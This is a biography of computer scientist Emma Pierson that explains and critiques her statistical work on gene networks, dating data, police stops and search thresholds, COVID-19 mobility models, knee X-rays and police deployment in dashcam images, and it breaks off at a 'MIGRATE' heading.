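# Emma Pierson: a professional biography

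## From physics to statistics: Stanford, 23andMe, journalism and Oxford (to 2015)

Emma Pierson is an American computer scientist who uses statistics and machine learning to study inequality and health care. She is an assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley, where she holds an endowed post and belongs to the core faculty of the Computational Precision Health program, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Emma Pierson*. She grew up in Arlington, Virginia, and finished a physics degree and a master's in computer science at Stanford in 2013. She then spent about a year in industry before completing a master's in statistics at Oxford (2014 to 2015) and a doctorate in computer science at Stanford (2015 to 2020), according to the dates in Coursalytics' *Emma Pierson*. She went on to Microsoft Research. In 2021 she joined Cornell Tech, Cornell University's New York City campus,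 and she later moved to Berkeley.

Machine learning means computer methods that learn to predict or classify from examples instead of following hand-written rules. A disparity is a measured difference between groups in treatment or outcome, whatever its cause. Discrimination means treating people differently because of the group they belong to, for instance by acting on less evidence against one group. A disparity can exist without discrimination, and much of Pierson's later work is about distinguishing the two. Health equity is the aim that no group has worse health or care because of avoidable disadvantage. In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Pierson said that she came to equity as a statistician, by following the large signals that age, race, gender and socioeconomic status produce in data, and that her interest did not exactly start from ideology.

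### Stanford

Pierson entered Stanford in 2009 and chose physics. Halfway through her degree, she told Schmidt Sciences, she learned that she had inherited a mutation that carries a high risk of cancer. She then read a paper from the group of Stanford computer scientist Daphne Koller about a program that predicted cancer patients' outcomes from images of their cells. The paper drew her to computer science and computational biology.

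She kept the physics major and added graduate courses in computer science, her school friend Jacob Steinhardt recalled in The Stanford Daily's *Passion and academic acumen lead Pierson to Rhodes* (2014). She was also president of the Stanford Debate Society and took second place in the 2013 national championships. That year Stanford gave her its Deans' Award for Academic Achievement, citing her physics, machine learning, statistics, writing and debating.

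At Stanford, Pierson also did research outside biology. She and the psychologist Noah Goodman studied why people want news that they cannot act on, such as whether they are about to gain or lose money. Classical decision theory predicts that people will be indifferent to such news. In *Uncertainty and Denial* (2014), Pierson and Goodman found that people wanted free news more as the event became more likely, but when the news had a price, their interest peaked at intermediate probabilities. They proposed that this happens because planning for an event takes mental effort. Someone almost sure that the event is coming may as well plan for it, and someone almost sure that it is not may as well ignore it, so news is worth paying for mainly when people are unsure. Other researchers have since adapted the model to study anxiety, in *The Value of Non-Instrumental Information in Anxiety*.

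### Gene networks in 35 tissues

Her main biology study from this period was with Koller, Alexis Battle and Sara Mostafavi. Brain and skin cells carry the same DNA but use different genes. To see which genes work together in a tissue, biologists can measure gene activity in many people and link genes whose levels rise and fall together. They call the result a co-expression network.

The team had 9,998 genes, with about 50 million possible links between them, but only about two dozen samples for each of 13 brain tissues. Analyzing each tissue alone would have produced mostly noise, while pooling all the tissues would have provided enough data but erased the differences the team wanted to find.

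Pierson, Koller and colleagues (2015), in *Sharing and Specificity of Co-expression Networks across 35 Human Tissues*, took a middle course with an algorithm named GNAT. It first sorts the tissues into a family tree by their average gene activity, so that the brain regions sit on one branch and the two skin tissues on another. Then it learns a network for each tissue separately. At every branching point it forms a kind of average of the networks below, and it relearns each tissue's network with a penalty for straying from that average. The last two steps repeat until the networks settle. For tissue *k*, the algorithm looks for the matrix of links S that maximizes

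(n/2) · (log det S − tr(SΣ)) − λ₁‖S‖₁ − λ₂‖S − S_parent‖²

Here n is the number of samples and Σ describes how the genes vary together in them. The first term favors a close fit to the tissue's own data, the second keeps the number of links small, and the third makes the tissue's network more like those of related tissues. Because n multiplies only the first term, the network depends mostly on the tissue's own data when there are many samples, and heavily on related tissues when there are few.

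To test the method, the team hid a fifth of the samples at a time and measured how probable the hidden samples were under each network. GNAT did better than separate networks for each tissue, and a single network for all tissues did far worse. GNAT's links agreed with two existing databases well above chance, but separate networks agreed with the first about as well and with the second slightly better. Pierson and colleagues suspected that this was because the makers of the second database had also treated each tissue separately.

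Individual links were also unreliable. When the team reran the method on four fifths of the samples, only 38% of the links in an average tissue reappeared. That was still more than 100 times as many as expected by chance, and the team said that its broad conclusions were more reliable than any single link. The main conclusion was that proteins that switch genes on in a particular tissue act as hubs there, and were 58% more likely to connect to genes with that tissue's special functions than to other genes.

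Claims about differences between tissues need some care. In *Differential coexpression in human tissues*, Farahbod and Pavlidis (2018) built networks for five tissues and warned that a gene pair can seem to gain or lose a link because the genes' average activity differs. They estimated that this problem could affect up to 75% of apparent differences. They did not re-examine GNAT's networks, but the warning concerns the sort of pattern Pierson's team had noticed, in which the switching proteins whose activity rose most in a tissue also tended to become better connected there.

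### Coursera, 23andMe and the couples

Pierson had held two jobs by the time the gene-network paper appeared in May 2015. The first was at Coursera, an online course company. The Rhodes Trust's *Emma Pierson*, a short biography from the second half of 2013, lists it as her current employer. By 12 December 2013 she had moved to 23andMe, which sells DNA tests to consumers. In a blog post from that day, *#23andStupid vs. #nannystate* (2013), she described sitting at her desk there the previous Thursday. She was still at the company, as a computational biologist, the following August, according to the American Mathematical Society's *Regression, Twitter, and #Ferguson* (2014).

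Her best-documented work at 23andMe concerns couples. For Valentine's Day 2014, the company analyzed 15,298 pairs who had children together. 23andMe (2014) reported that partners tended to resemble each other in age, education, body mass index and readiness to apologize. Among the exceptions, morning people were more likely to be with night people, and people with a good sense of direction with people who lacked one. Pierson's part included an analysis of happiness, which found that couples with similar body mass indexes said they were happier, while similarity in height made no difference.

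She used the same couples in "In the End, People May Really Just Want to Date Themselves" (9 April 2014), an article for the statistics-focused news site FiveThirtyEight. She began this analysis with strangers, using a million matches made by the dating site eHarmony's algorithm, with 102 traits for each user. Women preferred men who resembled them on all 102 traits, according to Refinery29's *You Might Want To Rethink That Whole "Opposites Attract" Thing*. Men were less particular, but they also tended to prefer women similar to them in height or attractiveness.

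Peters's *Your Ideal Partner's Basically Your Clone* recounts how Pierson separated two patterns in people's preferences that a single average would hide. People who are religious or have children, for example, want the same in a partner, while people who aren't or don't do not. Everyone wants traits such as good looks, but people who have them want them more. Pierson then used the 23andMe couples to check whether these preferences matched the partners people ended up with. Partners were positively correlated on 97% of the traits, so the more one partner had of a trait, the more the other tended to have.

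That figure reflects only the direction of the correlations, not their size. With 15,298 couples, chance alone rarely produces a correlation beyond about 0.016, where 1 is perfect agreement, so a link far too weak to notice in daily life would still be statistically significant. A correlation between partners also doesn't show that people were looking for someone similar. If everyone wants the best-looking partner available, the best-looking people pair off with each other, then the next best-looking do the same, and partners end up alike even though nobody preferred similarity. Couples may also grow alike. Two people who hike together may have met on a trail, or one may have talked the other into it. Aaron Kleinman, a colleague at 23andMe, adjusted for age and ethnicity, which removes some of the resemblance that comes from moving in the same circles, but not the resemblance that develops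 after couples get together.

The eHarmony users had yet to meet, so they could not have grown alike, but these data have another problem. Users saw only the people the algorithm had picked for them, based on a questionnaire that originally had 450 items, as Marinova (2017) described in *How Dating Site eHarmony Uses Machine Learning to Help You Find Love*. If the algorithm had already removed badly mismatched pairs, Pierson could measure only the preference for similarity that remained among fairly similar people. This might make the preference look weaker than it is, or distort it differently for different traits. Outsiders could not work out which, because eHarmony kept the details of its formula secret, a practice that Scientific American's *The Scientific Flaws of Online Dating Sites* criticized. Both datasets included only heterosexual couples.

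Her general conclusion has still held up. *News flash: opposites don't actually attract* (2023), from the University of Colorado Boulder, describes a review of 199 studies, the oldest from 1903, and an analysis of 133 traits in almost 80,000 British couples, again all opposite-sex. 23andMe (2017) described a study of more than 24,000 couples, about half of them its customers, that used traits predicted from DNA to help separate choosing a similar partner from growing alike. Living together can change a person's weight but not the weight that their genes predict.

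### Blog and journalism

Before FiveThirtyEight, Pierson was already writing for the public on her blog, *Obsession with Regression*, which mixed explanation with small investigations. *In which I use regression to cope with my childhood insecurities* (2013) uses basketball to explain regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Of the 100 top scorers of 2012, 64 scored less in 2013, because only skill, not luck, carries over from season to season.

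Pierson's December 2013 post took on a riskier subject, her employer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had ordered 23andMe to stop giving customers reports on their health risks, and Pierson collected more than 4,300 tweets about the order over 48 hours. About 74% were near-copies of earlier tweets. Of the 16 tweets with profanity, a tiny sample, 15 blamed the FDA. Pierson pointed out her conflict of interest, put the tweets online for others to check, and added that Twitter users were probably inclined to like 23andMe anyway.

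She later published seven pieces in Quartz, an online business magazine, between November 2014 and April 2017, on subjects from film critics to a basketball player's scoring streak. For the first two, she mapped the argument on Twitter after a police officer killed Michael Brown, a Black teenager, in Ferguson, Missouri. Each point on the map was one of the most talkative users, and a line joined two users if one had mentioned the other, as IVN's *Twitter Analysis Reveals Deep Political Divide over Ferguson Shooting* (2014) explained. The points fell into two clusters with little between them. Users in one were largely conservative and backed the police, while those in the other were more liberal and African-American and backed Brown.

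Two months later she looked at a friendlier Twitter conversation about race, which followed a grand jury's decision not to bring charges over the death of Eric Garner in New York. It also had two clusters, but they shared stories and answered criticism. In Quartz's *Why Eric Garner played out on Twitter differently than Ferguson*, Pierson reported that self-described liberals and conservatives had tweeted about equally over Ferguson, whereas liberals outnumbered conservatives about six to one in part of the new conversation. Much of the harmony arose because few conservatives were taking part, not because Twitter had become more civil. Even that was uncertain, she added, since people who dislike a hashtag may comment without using it.

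In January 2015 she wrote for a New York Times blog about the paper's comment section. She had analyzed nearly a million comments from June 2013 to January 2014. Women wrote 25% of them, though they were 44% of the paper's readers, and their comments drew more recommendations on average, according to Refinery29's *Yet Another Troubling Gender Gap Has Emerged* (2014). Because the 25% is a share of comments, a few prolific men could account for part of the gap. Women's comments may have drawn more recommendations because they were better, or because only the more confident women commented. Pierson's suggestions included more female bylines, since women commented more on articles by women. In remarks quoted in Flavorwire's *Why Women Don't Read the Comments*, she also raised the possibility that men should talk less, and said this had not occurred to her while she was analyzing the data. The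 Times drew on her findings when it developed a new commenting platform, and the full study became a conference paper, *Outnumbered but Well-Spoken* (2015).

### Oxford

By then Pierson was in England. In November 2013 the Rhodes Trust, which pays for graduate study at Oxford, had chosen her as one of 32 American scholars from 857 candidates endorsed by their universities, according to The Stanford Daily's *Three from Stanford named Rhodes Scholars* (2013). She told The Stanford Daily the following January that she had not expected it, saying "this isn't false modesty, it's just statistics." She planned to do a doctorate in computational biology at Oxford and then become a professor in the field, and she put off a Hertz Fellowship, a grant for doctoral study, to go. But she stayed only a year, at St Anne's College, and took a master's in statistics.

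There she worked with the statistician Christopher Yau on measurements of gene activity in single cells. A single cell holds so little material that the instruments often miss an active gene and record a zero. Standard methods for summarizing such data treat each zero as a true absence of activity, so two cells of the same type can look very different just because the instruments missed different genes in each.

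*ZIFA* (Pierson and Yau, 2015) models the missing readings directly. Each cell has a position on a simple underlying map, and that position determines the expected activity of every gene. Some readings then drop to zero at random, with probability exp(−λx²), where x is the gene's activity and λ is a number fitted to the data. If λ is 0.1, a gene with activity 2 reads as zero about 67% of the time, and one with activity 5 only about 8%. The program infers the map from the readings and fills in likely values for the zeros.

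In simulations, where Pierson and Yau knew the true map, ZIFA recovered distances between cells better than the standard methods, even when the zeros did not follow the rule it assumed. On four real datasets, it matched the distribution of unseen readings better than two standard models for at least 80% of genes. The second test is weaker evidence because the standard models assume bell-shaped data and cannot produce large numbers of exact zeros, so they were bound to do badly. A better match to the readings also does not prove that ZIFA's map of the cells is more accurate.

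ZIFA was also slow, taking about an hour on the largest dataset, while older methods took seconds. *A Comparison for Dimensionality Reduction Methods of Single-Cell RNA-seq Data*, from 2021, likewise describes ZIFA as more powerful but requiring more computation. *A GLM-based zero-inflated generalized Poisson factor model for analyzing microbiome data*, from 2024, criticizes ZIFA for first converting whole-number counts to a continuous scale, which may lose information. The ZIFA paper came out in November 2015, when Pierson was already back at Stanford for a doctorate in computer science.

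## The Stanford doctorate and Microsoft Research: police stops, phone movements and knee pain (2015 to 2021)

Pierson had planned a doctorate in computational biology, but at Stanford she turned to inequality. Her supervisor was Jure Leskovec, a computer scientist who works on large networks. In the Hertz Foundation's *Using Data Science to Highlight Societal Inequities* (2021), she said Leskovec gave her the freedom to study inequality in health care, and the Hertz Fellowship let her work with many people as her interests shifted. She finished in 2020 and joined Microsoft Research New England, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some accounts call her a postdoc there, but the Hertz Foundation called her a senior researcher in April 2021. She left for Cornell Tech that summer.

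In her thesis, *Data science for social equality* (2020), Pierson used two examples from health and two from policing to argue that machine learning can reduce inequality. Earlier research on fairness in algorithms had mostly shown how it can make inequality worse.

One of the health examples came from her work on the menstrual cycle, the subject of three papers she co-wrote as a student. Using records from a women's health app, she separated changes in mood, behavior and vital signs into daily, weekly, seasonal and menstrual cycles. The menstrual cycle was the largest of the four, but earlier analyses had often left it out. Women who track their health in an app may differ from other women, so the ranking might not hold for everyone. Pierson told the Hertz Foundation that researchers had sometimes excluded women from medical studies for being too "volatile."

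### Police stops

American police forces each record traffic stops in their own format, and many release no records. Cheryl Phillips, a journalism lecturer at Stanford, had her graduate students obtain raw records, and Stanford News (2020) described the resulting study as the end of a five-year collaboration. An early version, *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017), covered 60 million stops by state patrols in 20 states. Pierson, the Stanford professor Sharad Goel and nine colleagues published the final version in *Nature Human Behaviour* in May 2020. They had asked all 50 state patrols and more than 100 city police departments for data. They received 255 million records and could use about 95 million, from 21 state patrols and 35 cities.

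Many of the records contained errors. Texas troopers had listed many Hispanic drivers as white. Only 37% of drivers with typically Hispanic surnames were recorded as Hispanic in Texas, compared with 70% in Colorado and 79% in Arizona. The team used surnames to relabel about 1.9 million Texas stops.

City police made 0.20 stops a year per Black resident and 0.14 per white resident. This disparity alone doesn't establish discrimination, because Black residents might drive more, and nobody knows the race of everyone who breaks a traffic law. The veil-of-darkness test, which Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway introduced in 2006, avoids this problem by comparing stops made at the same time of day in daylight and in darkness, such as at 7 p.m. in summer and in winter. If officers single out Black drivers, the Black share of stops should fall when race is harder to see. In Texas, about 25% of drivers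 stopped just before sunset were Black, compared with about 20% just after dusk, according to NYU.

Because the mix of drivers may also change with the seasons, Pierson and her colleagues based their main estimate on the 60 days around each clock change, which shifts the time of dusk overnight. Darkness lowered the odds that a stopped driver was Black by about 3% for state patrols and 4% for city police. If 20% of the drivers stopped in daylight were Black, a little over 19% of those stopped after dark would be. The drop is statistically clear, but much smaller than the Texas example suggests, and smaller than the 5% to 10% that NYU gave for the stops as a whole.

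Discrimination can be substantial even when the drop is small, because street lamps let officers see some drivers at night. Officers also notice broken tail lights more easily after dark, so if Black drivers have more broken tail lights, the extra stops would offset part of the drop. The test could also overstate discrimination if Black and white drivers change their driving differently when it gets dark.

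### The bar for a search

The team had enough data on searches from eight state patrols and six city departments. After a stop, officers there searched Black and Hispanic drivers about twice as often as white drivers. This gap could reflect discrimination or a difference in how often drivers in each group carry contraband. The economist Gary Becker had proposed comparing how often searches of each group succeed. If officers find contraband less often when they search one group, they seem to be searching that group on weaker evidence.

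This outcome test can go wrong, as an example from the study shows. Suppose officers search anyone with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. White drivers have either a 5% or a 75% chance, and Black drivers either 5% or 50%. Officers then search only the higher-risk drivers in each group, and find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of Black drivers. The outcome test would indicate discrimination against Black drivers, even though officers apply the same 10% threshold to both groups. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. Discrimination here means searching one group at a lower threshold, but the success rate is an average over everyone searched, so it also depends on how far above the threshold those drivers are.

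Camelia Simoiu, Sam Corbett-Davies and Goel designed the threshold test to estimate the bar itself. They introduced it in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016), with data on 4.5 million stops in North Carolina. The test assumes that an officer boils down everything suspicious about a driver to one signal, *x*, and searches if *x* is above a cutoff, *c*. Drivers with contraband tend to give off a stronger signal. If φ is the share of a group's drivers who carry contraband, then

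search rate = φ · P(x > c | carrying) + (1 − φ) · P(x > c | not carrying)

success rate = φ · P(x > c | carrying) / search rate

The threshold is the chance of finding contraband on a driver whose signal is exactly at the cutoff. A lower threshold for one group means officers search its members on less evidence.

For each group in each county, the search rate and the success rate are known, but the model has three unknowns: φ (the share of drivers carrying contraband), the search threshold, and how far the signals of carriers and non-carriers differ. Different combinations of these can therefore fit the same data. Suppose police search 10% of drivers and a fifth of the searches succeed. With bell-shaped signals, the threshold is about 10% if 4% of drivers carry contraband, but under 5% if 2.5% do. To narrow the possibilities, the model assumes that a group's risk in a county combines one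 term for the group and another for the county, so each county's data help to interpret the others'.

Pierson's own contribution was speed. The original test took hours to run. Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017), in *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination*, replaced its risk curves with a family that computers can handle more easily, which cut the time to minutes, and tried the new version on 2.7 million stops of pedestrians in New York City. The national study used a variant of it and produced these averages:

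| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| State patrols: drivers searched | 1.9% | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| State patrols: searches that found contraband | 32.0% | 29.4% | 24.3% |
| State patrols: estimated threshold | 20.9% | 16.0% | 13.9% |
| City police: drivers searched | 3.9% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| City police: searches that found contraband | 18.2% | 13.9% | 11.0% |
| City police: estimated threshold | 10.0% | 5.0% | 4.6% |

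In searches by state patrols, officers found contraband on Black drivers almost as often as on white drivers, yet the estimated search threshold for Black drivers was clearly lower. The team attributed this to a small number of Black drivers with a high estimated risk, who pushed up the success rate.

As Pierson and her colleagues said in the paper, that explanation depends on the shape of the risk curves, which nobody observes. They tightened the model's starting assumptions by half, then by half again, and got nearly identical results, but this did not test other shapes. They also warned that the test could give wrong results if search policies differed within a county, or if officers suspected Black and Hispanic drivers of more serious crimes and so had a reason to act on less evidence.

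Goel later moved to a simpler method. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, criticized the threshold test for being sensitive to the exact form of the model. They proved that if police search one group more often than another but find contraband less often when they do, the police must be applying a lower threshold to that group, provided that the groups' risk curves satisfy one condition. Roughly, as risk increases, one group's share of the drivers at each level of risk must either keep rising or keep falling. The condition can fail if officers find it easier to judge risk in one group than in the other. It held approximately in data from lending, education and criminal justice.

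The averages in the table show this pattern for both Black and Hispanic drivers, in the states and in the cities. This check is rough because the averages combine many places, but it supports the study's main conclusion without using the disputed model. Gaebler and Goel also found widespread discrimination in searches when they applied their test to 2.8 million stops in California. *Empirical Analysis of Racial Disparities in Policing* (Premkumar, Lofstrom and colleagues, 2025) reported that California police searched Black people more often and found less.

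Yuan and Ye (2026) objected in *The Cross-Context Threshold Test* to running the threshold test separately on daytime and nighttime stops, because the model may then estimate different risk curves for the same people. They attributed this practice to the 2020 study, but that study's main text uses darkness to study stops and the threshold test to study searches. The objection therefore matters more for combining the two tests than for the results above.

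The team also found that searches fell sharply in Colorado and Washington after both states legalized recreational marijuana at the end of 2012. There was no such drop in 12 states that had not legalized it. In the year after legalization, police in the two states searched about a third fewer drivers who turned out to have no contraband. They still required less suspicion to search Black and Hispanic drivers than to search white drivers.

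### Los Angeles and COVID-19 testing

The researchers helped Los Angeles Times reporters use their methods, according to the Hertz Foundation. Criminal Legal News' *LAPD Engaged in Racial Profiling in Traffic Stops* reported that the newspaper analyzed 385,000 stops by Los Angeles police between July 2018 and April 2019. Police searched 24% of the Black people they stopped, 16% of Latinos and 5% of white people, and found contraband on 17% of the Black people they searched, 16% of Latinos and 20% of white people, according to Our Weekly (2019). These figures also fit Gaebler and Goel's pattern.

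The Hertz Foundation says that the police department changed its policies in response, but it doesn't say which ones. Pierson told Schmidt Sciences that the national study eventually influenced policing policy in major American cities. She added that the journalists she worked with had written about the analysis to increase its effect on policymakers.

In late 2020 she applied the same mathematics to medicine in *Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests*. Tests replace searches, and infections replace contraband. Here the group facing the higher bar is the disadvantaged one, because a test helps the person who gets it. The Hertz Foundation reported that the evidence suggested Black patients got tests only when they were much more likely to be infected.

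The parallel is imperfect because an officer usually decides whom to search, while getting a COVID-19 test in 2020 also depended on whether someone looked for one, lived near a testing site and could take time off work. A higher testing threshold for Black patients is therefore a sign of unequal access, but not necessarily of doctors asking for more evidence.

### Phone movements and COVID-19

Near the end of her doctorate, Pierson was using cell phone data to study how much rich and poor people mix. When the pandemic began, she and her collaborators saw that the same data could help explain how the virus spread. Serina Chang, Pierson and Pang Wei Koh were joint first authors of the resulting paper, written with Leskovec and others and published in *Nature*.

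*Mobility network models of COVID-19 explain inequities and inform reopening* combines data on phone movements with a standard epidemic model, in which people are susceptible, exposed, infectious or removed. The data came from the company SafeGraph and covered 98 million people in 10 large metropolitan areas from March to May 2020. For every hour, the data give the number of people from each of about 57,000 neighborhoods who visited each of about 553,000 places, such as restaurants and grocery stores.

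Each neighborhood starts with a few infections. The model moves people hour by hour according to the phone data. When infectious and susceptible people are in the same place, the chance that a susceptible person catches the virus depends on the floor area, the length of the visits and the number of infectious visitors. People can also catch it at home. The team adjusted the model until its case total for each metropolitan area matched the official count.

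The model correctly predicted more infections in poorer and less white neighborhoods, for two reasons. Residents there could not cut back their movements as much, partly because more of them were essential workers. The places they visited were also more crowded.

The finding about movement comes directly from the phone data, and *Human mobility and the infectious disease transmission*, a systematic review, cites many other studies in which people in poorer areas kept moving during the pandemic. The evidence for the second reason, crowding, is weaker because the researchers built into the model the assumption that crowding spreads the virus. *What's next*, a review of such models, points out that this makes crowding a hypothesis about why poorer people had more infections. The model shows that differences in movement would be enough to produce a gap in infections, but crowded homes might produce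 one too. The team did not fit the model to data on where people were infected because none existed on a large scale.

*Neighborhood socioeconomic inequality based on everyday mobility predicts COVID-19 infection*, a separate study of San Francisco, the Seattle area and Wisconsin, supports the general idea. The disadvantage of the neighborhoods residents were connected to through visits predicted infections better than the disadvantage of their own neighborhood. This study was also observational, so it could not establish causation.

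The team then simulated reopening. In Chicago, 10% of places accounted for 85% of the predicted infections outside the home. These places tended to be crowded, with visitors who stayed a long time, which made occupancy limits attractive. Capping every place in Chicago at 20% of its maximum occupancy reduced visits by only 42%, because the cap had no effect in quiet hours, and it prevented infections more efficiently than reducing all visits equally. Fully reopening restaurants, gyms, hotels and cafes produced the largest increases in infections. Restaurants ranked high partly because there are so many of them, so the ranking did not measure the risk of a single meal out.

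The phone data tracked children under 13 poorly, so the team did not study schools, and they left out public transportation for a similar reason. The model also did not account for changes in mask-wearing. Erfani and Frias-Martinez (2023) warned in *A fairness assessment of mobility-based COVID-19 case prediction models* that biases in who appears in phone data may make predictions less accurate for some groups, which would matter a great deal for a study of inequality. After publication, the team worked with public health departments on a dashboard. Pierson told the Hertz Foundation that the Biden administration was clearly thinking about the effects of reopening on disadvantaged groups, though "not necessarily as a result of our work."

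### Knee pain

Black patients with knee arthritis report more pain than white patients, even when doctors judge their knees to be equally damaged. Something outside the knee, such as stress, may make the pain worse, or doctors may be missing damage inside it. Doctors usually rely on the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a score that radiologists assign from an X-ray. Kellgren and Lawrence developed it decades ago in white British populations.

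Pierson, Leskovec, the economists David Cutler and Sendhil Mullainathan, and the physician Ziad Obermeyer tested the second explanation in a January 2021 paper in *Nature Medicine*. They used X-rays and pain reports from 4,172 Americans who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. Most earlier programs for reading knee X-rays had learned to reproduce the radiologist's grade, so they would have missed whatever it missed. Pierson's team trained a neural network mainly to predict the patient's own pain score. They also trained it to predict the grade and 18 other features that radiologists record, to steer it toward medically meaningful parts of the image. They set aside 1,295 of the patients for testing.

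They measured the racial gap with a simple equation:

pain = a + b · (patient is Black) + c · (severity of arthritis)

Here *b* is the gap that remains between patients with equally severe arthritis. Without any measure of severity, it was 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced it to 9.7, and adjusting for the network's score reduced it to 6.1. The grade accounted for 9% of the gap and the network's score for 43%, with a margin of error from 33% to 56%. For the gap between lower- and higher-income patients, the grade accounted for 16% and the network's score for 32%.

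The network might have learned to recognize race and given Black patients higher pain scores because of some harmless feature of their X-rays. In that case, *b* would shrink even though the network had found no damage. The team responded that the network's score still predicted pain among patients of the same race, and did so better than the grade. The network had therefore learned more than race, but race may still have contributed to the 43%.

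The team also trained a network without any Black patients, so it could not have learned that Black patients report more pain. It still explained 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did, or roughly a fifth of the gap. Networks trained on equally large but diverse groups explained 4.9 times as much as the grade on average. Pierson and her colleagues concluded that diverse data helped the network find causes of pain that matter more for Black patients. That is plausible, but some of the difference could also come from the networks learning to identify patients' race.

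The network also did well when the team trained it on four of the study's five sites and tested it on the fifth. It explained 31% of the racial gap on average, compared with 7% for the grade. But all five sites belonged to one research project, and the team said the result needed confirmation in other populations. The researchers also could not identify which features of the knee the network used. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the grade, so it is a poor guide to how much pain any one person is in.

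The implications for treatment are even less certain. Formal guidelines for knee replacement require only some visible damage, although patients with higher arthritis grades get surgery more often. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, went further when it wrote that underserved patients fail to qualify because of how doctors grade their arthritis. The team simulated a rule that offered surgery to people with severe pain and severe arthritis. Using the network's score in place of the grade doubled the share of Black patients' knees that qualified, from 11% to 22%. The researchers called this analysis speculative because they had not observed how surgeons decide. They also did not test whether the newly eligible patients would have less pain after an operation, which would take a clinical trial.

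## Professor at Cornell Tech and UC Berkeley: posts, funding, honors and collaborators (since 2021)

Pierson started at Cornell Tech as an assistant professor of computer science in summer 2021. She also had a post at Weill Cornell Medical College, Cornell's medical school in New York City. UC Berkeley Engineering's *Giving Impact Report Spring 2025* includes her in the college's faculty class of winter 2025. Computational Precision Health, which Berkeley runs jointly with the University of California, San Francisco, dates her entry on its faculty list to 1 July 2024, so Berkeley had probably hired her well before she arrived.

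Pierson is a core member of the program's faculty, so she can advise doctoral dissertations. Serina Chang, her co-author on the study of phone movements, and Ziad Obermeyer, her co-author on the knee study, are also on its faculty. She holds the endowed Zhang Family professorship, according to the Hertz Foundation, and is affiliated with the Berkeley AI Research Lab and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, according to Schmidt Sciences.

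In two of her larger projects since 2021, Pierson and her co-authors used data that companies had collected for other reasons to fill gaps in public records. One project estimated where New York's police go, and the other estimated where Americans move.

### Police cars in dashcam images

The national study of traffic stops measured what officers did to drivers, but not where officers were deployed. The New York Police Department (NYPD) does not publish where its officers are. Their locations matter partly because a neighborhood with twice the patrols of another will probably have more arrests, and so look more dangerous, even if both have the same amount of crime. A program that learns from arrest records may then recommend sending even more officers there.

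In *Detecting disparities in police deployments using dashcam data*, Franchi, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2023) estimated police presence from photographs. Matt Franchi was a graduate student at Cornell Tech, and Pierson was the senior author. The team had 24.8 million photographs, taken between March and November 2020, from Nexar, a company that provides dashboard cameras to drivers for services such as Uber and Lyft. They licensed the photographs as part of a federally funded project on social distancing.

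About 4 million of the images came only from Manhattan and Brooklyn, and too many were from Thursday nights. The team therefore measured disparities with the other 20.8 million, which drivers' cameras took across the whole city at all hours from early October onward. Using these later images also avoided most of that year's protests over the killing of George Floyd, when blocked streets kept drivers away from some of the places with the most police.

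Only about one image in 100 showed a police vehicle, so a random sample would have given a machine-learning model few examples. Paid workers instead labeled 15,250 images taken within a quarter mile of a police station, where about 7% of images showed a police vehicle. A first version of the model then picked out likely police vehicles from 450,000 other images, and the researchers checked its choices by hand. The final training set had 9,449 images, half of them with police vehicles.

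The finished model still made mistakes, so the team did not simply count the images it flagged. They used a random sample of labeled images to estimate how often a flagged image really shows a police vehicle, and how often an unflagged one does. For each area they then calculated

share with police = (share flagged × chance that a flagged image shows police) + (share not flagged × chance that an unflagged image shows police)

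Suppose the model flags 2% of an area's images, and police vehicles really appear in 80% of flagged images and 0.3% of the others. The estimate is then 1.6% plus 0.3%, or about 1.9%. The areas were census block groups, which have a few hundred to a couple of thousand residents. To find the police presence where Asian New Yorkers live, for example, the team averaged the estimates for all block groups, weighting each by its share of the city's Asian residents.

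The correction works only if the model is equally accurate in different kinds of neighborhoods. The team found no significant differences in accuracy by racial makeup or income. The model missed more police vehicles near police stations, but adjusting for this hardly changed the main results. In Mehta's *The NYPD doesn’t report where it deploys police* (2023), an article for the New York news site Gothamist, the MIT researcher Dylan Hadfield-Menell praised the team for its particular care over such errors. Still, the test sample contained only 239 images with police vehicles, so the team could have missed a difference in accuracy of several percentage points, and some of the racial gaps are not much bigger than that.

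Police presence was 4.3 times the city average in Gramercy, a Manhattan neighborhood with a major police training center, and less than a quarter of the average in Arden Heights–Rossville, on Staten Island. In commercial areas, it was about twice the average.

The differences between groups were smaller. In residential areas, police presence was 8% above the city average for Black and Hispanic New Yorkers, 5% below it for white residents and 19% below it for Asian residents. It was 19% above the average for residents of the poorest quarter of block groups and 9% below it for those of the richest quarter. When the team included commercial areas, the richest quarter had the highest police presence, probably because of the heavily policed business districts in Manhattan.

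These figures show a disparity but can't establish discrimination. Franchi and his co-authors chose not to adjust for crime or anything else. They argued that unequal policing matters whatever its cause and that it distorts arrest data. Those are fair reasons to report the raw gap, but they leave open whether crime explains it.

Evidence from elsewhere suggests that crime is not the whole explanation. *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence* (Chen, Christensen and colleagues, 2023) used anonymized phone data to follow nearly 10,000 officers in 21 large American cities. For each extra percentage point of Black residents in a neighborhood, officers spent 0.27% more time there. The disparity remained after the researchers adjusted for population density, socioeconomic conditions and crime. Phones can also track officers who are not in marked cars. Franchi's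 team had tried to train a model to spot officers on foot, but the people labeling the images kept confusing them with construction workers and cyclists in reflective vests.

Pierson told Schmidt Sciences that public defenders took an interest in the work. She did not explain why, but a likely reason is that some risk scores courts use before trial draw on arrests or convictions, so a lawyer could argue that a client's record partly reflects how heavily police patrol the client's neighborhood. The map cannot show that for any individual, since it covers a few weeks of one unusual year.

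The researchers recommended that police publish deployment figures by neighborhood. Police have resisted such requests, citing public safety, but the researchers pointed out that far more detailed data on stops, arrests and shootings are already public. The NYPD did not answer Mehta's questions about why it withholds the figures.

### MIGRATE

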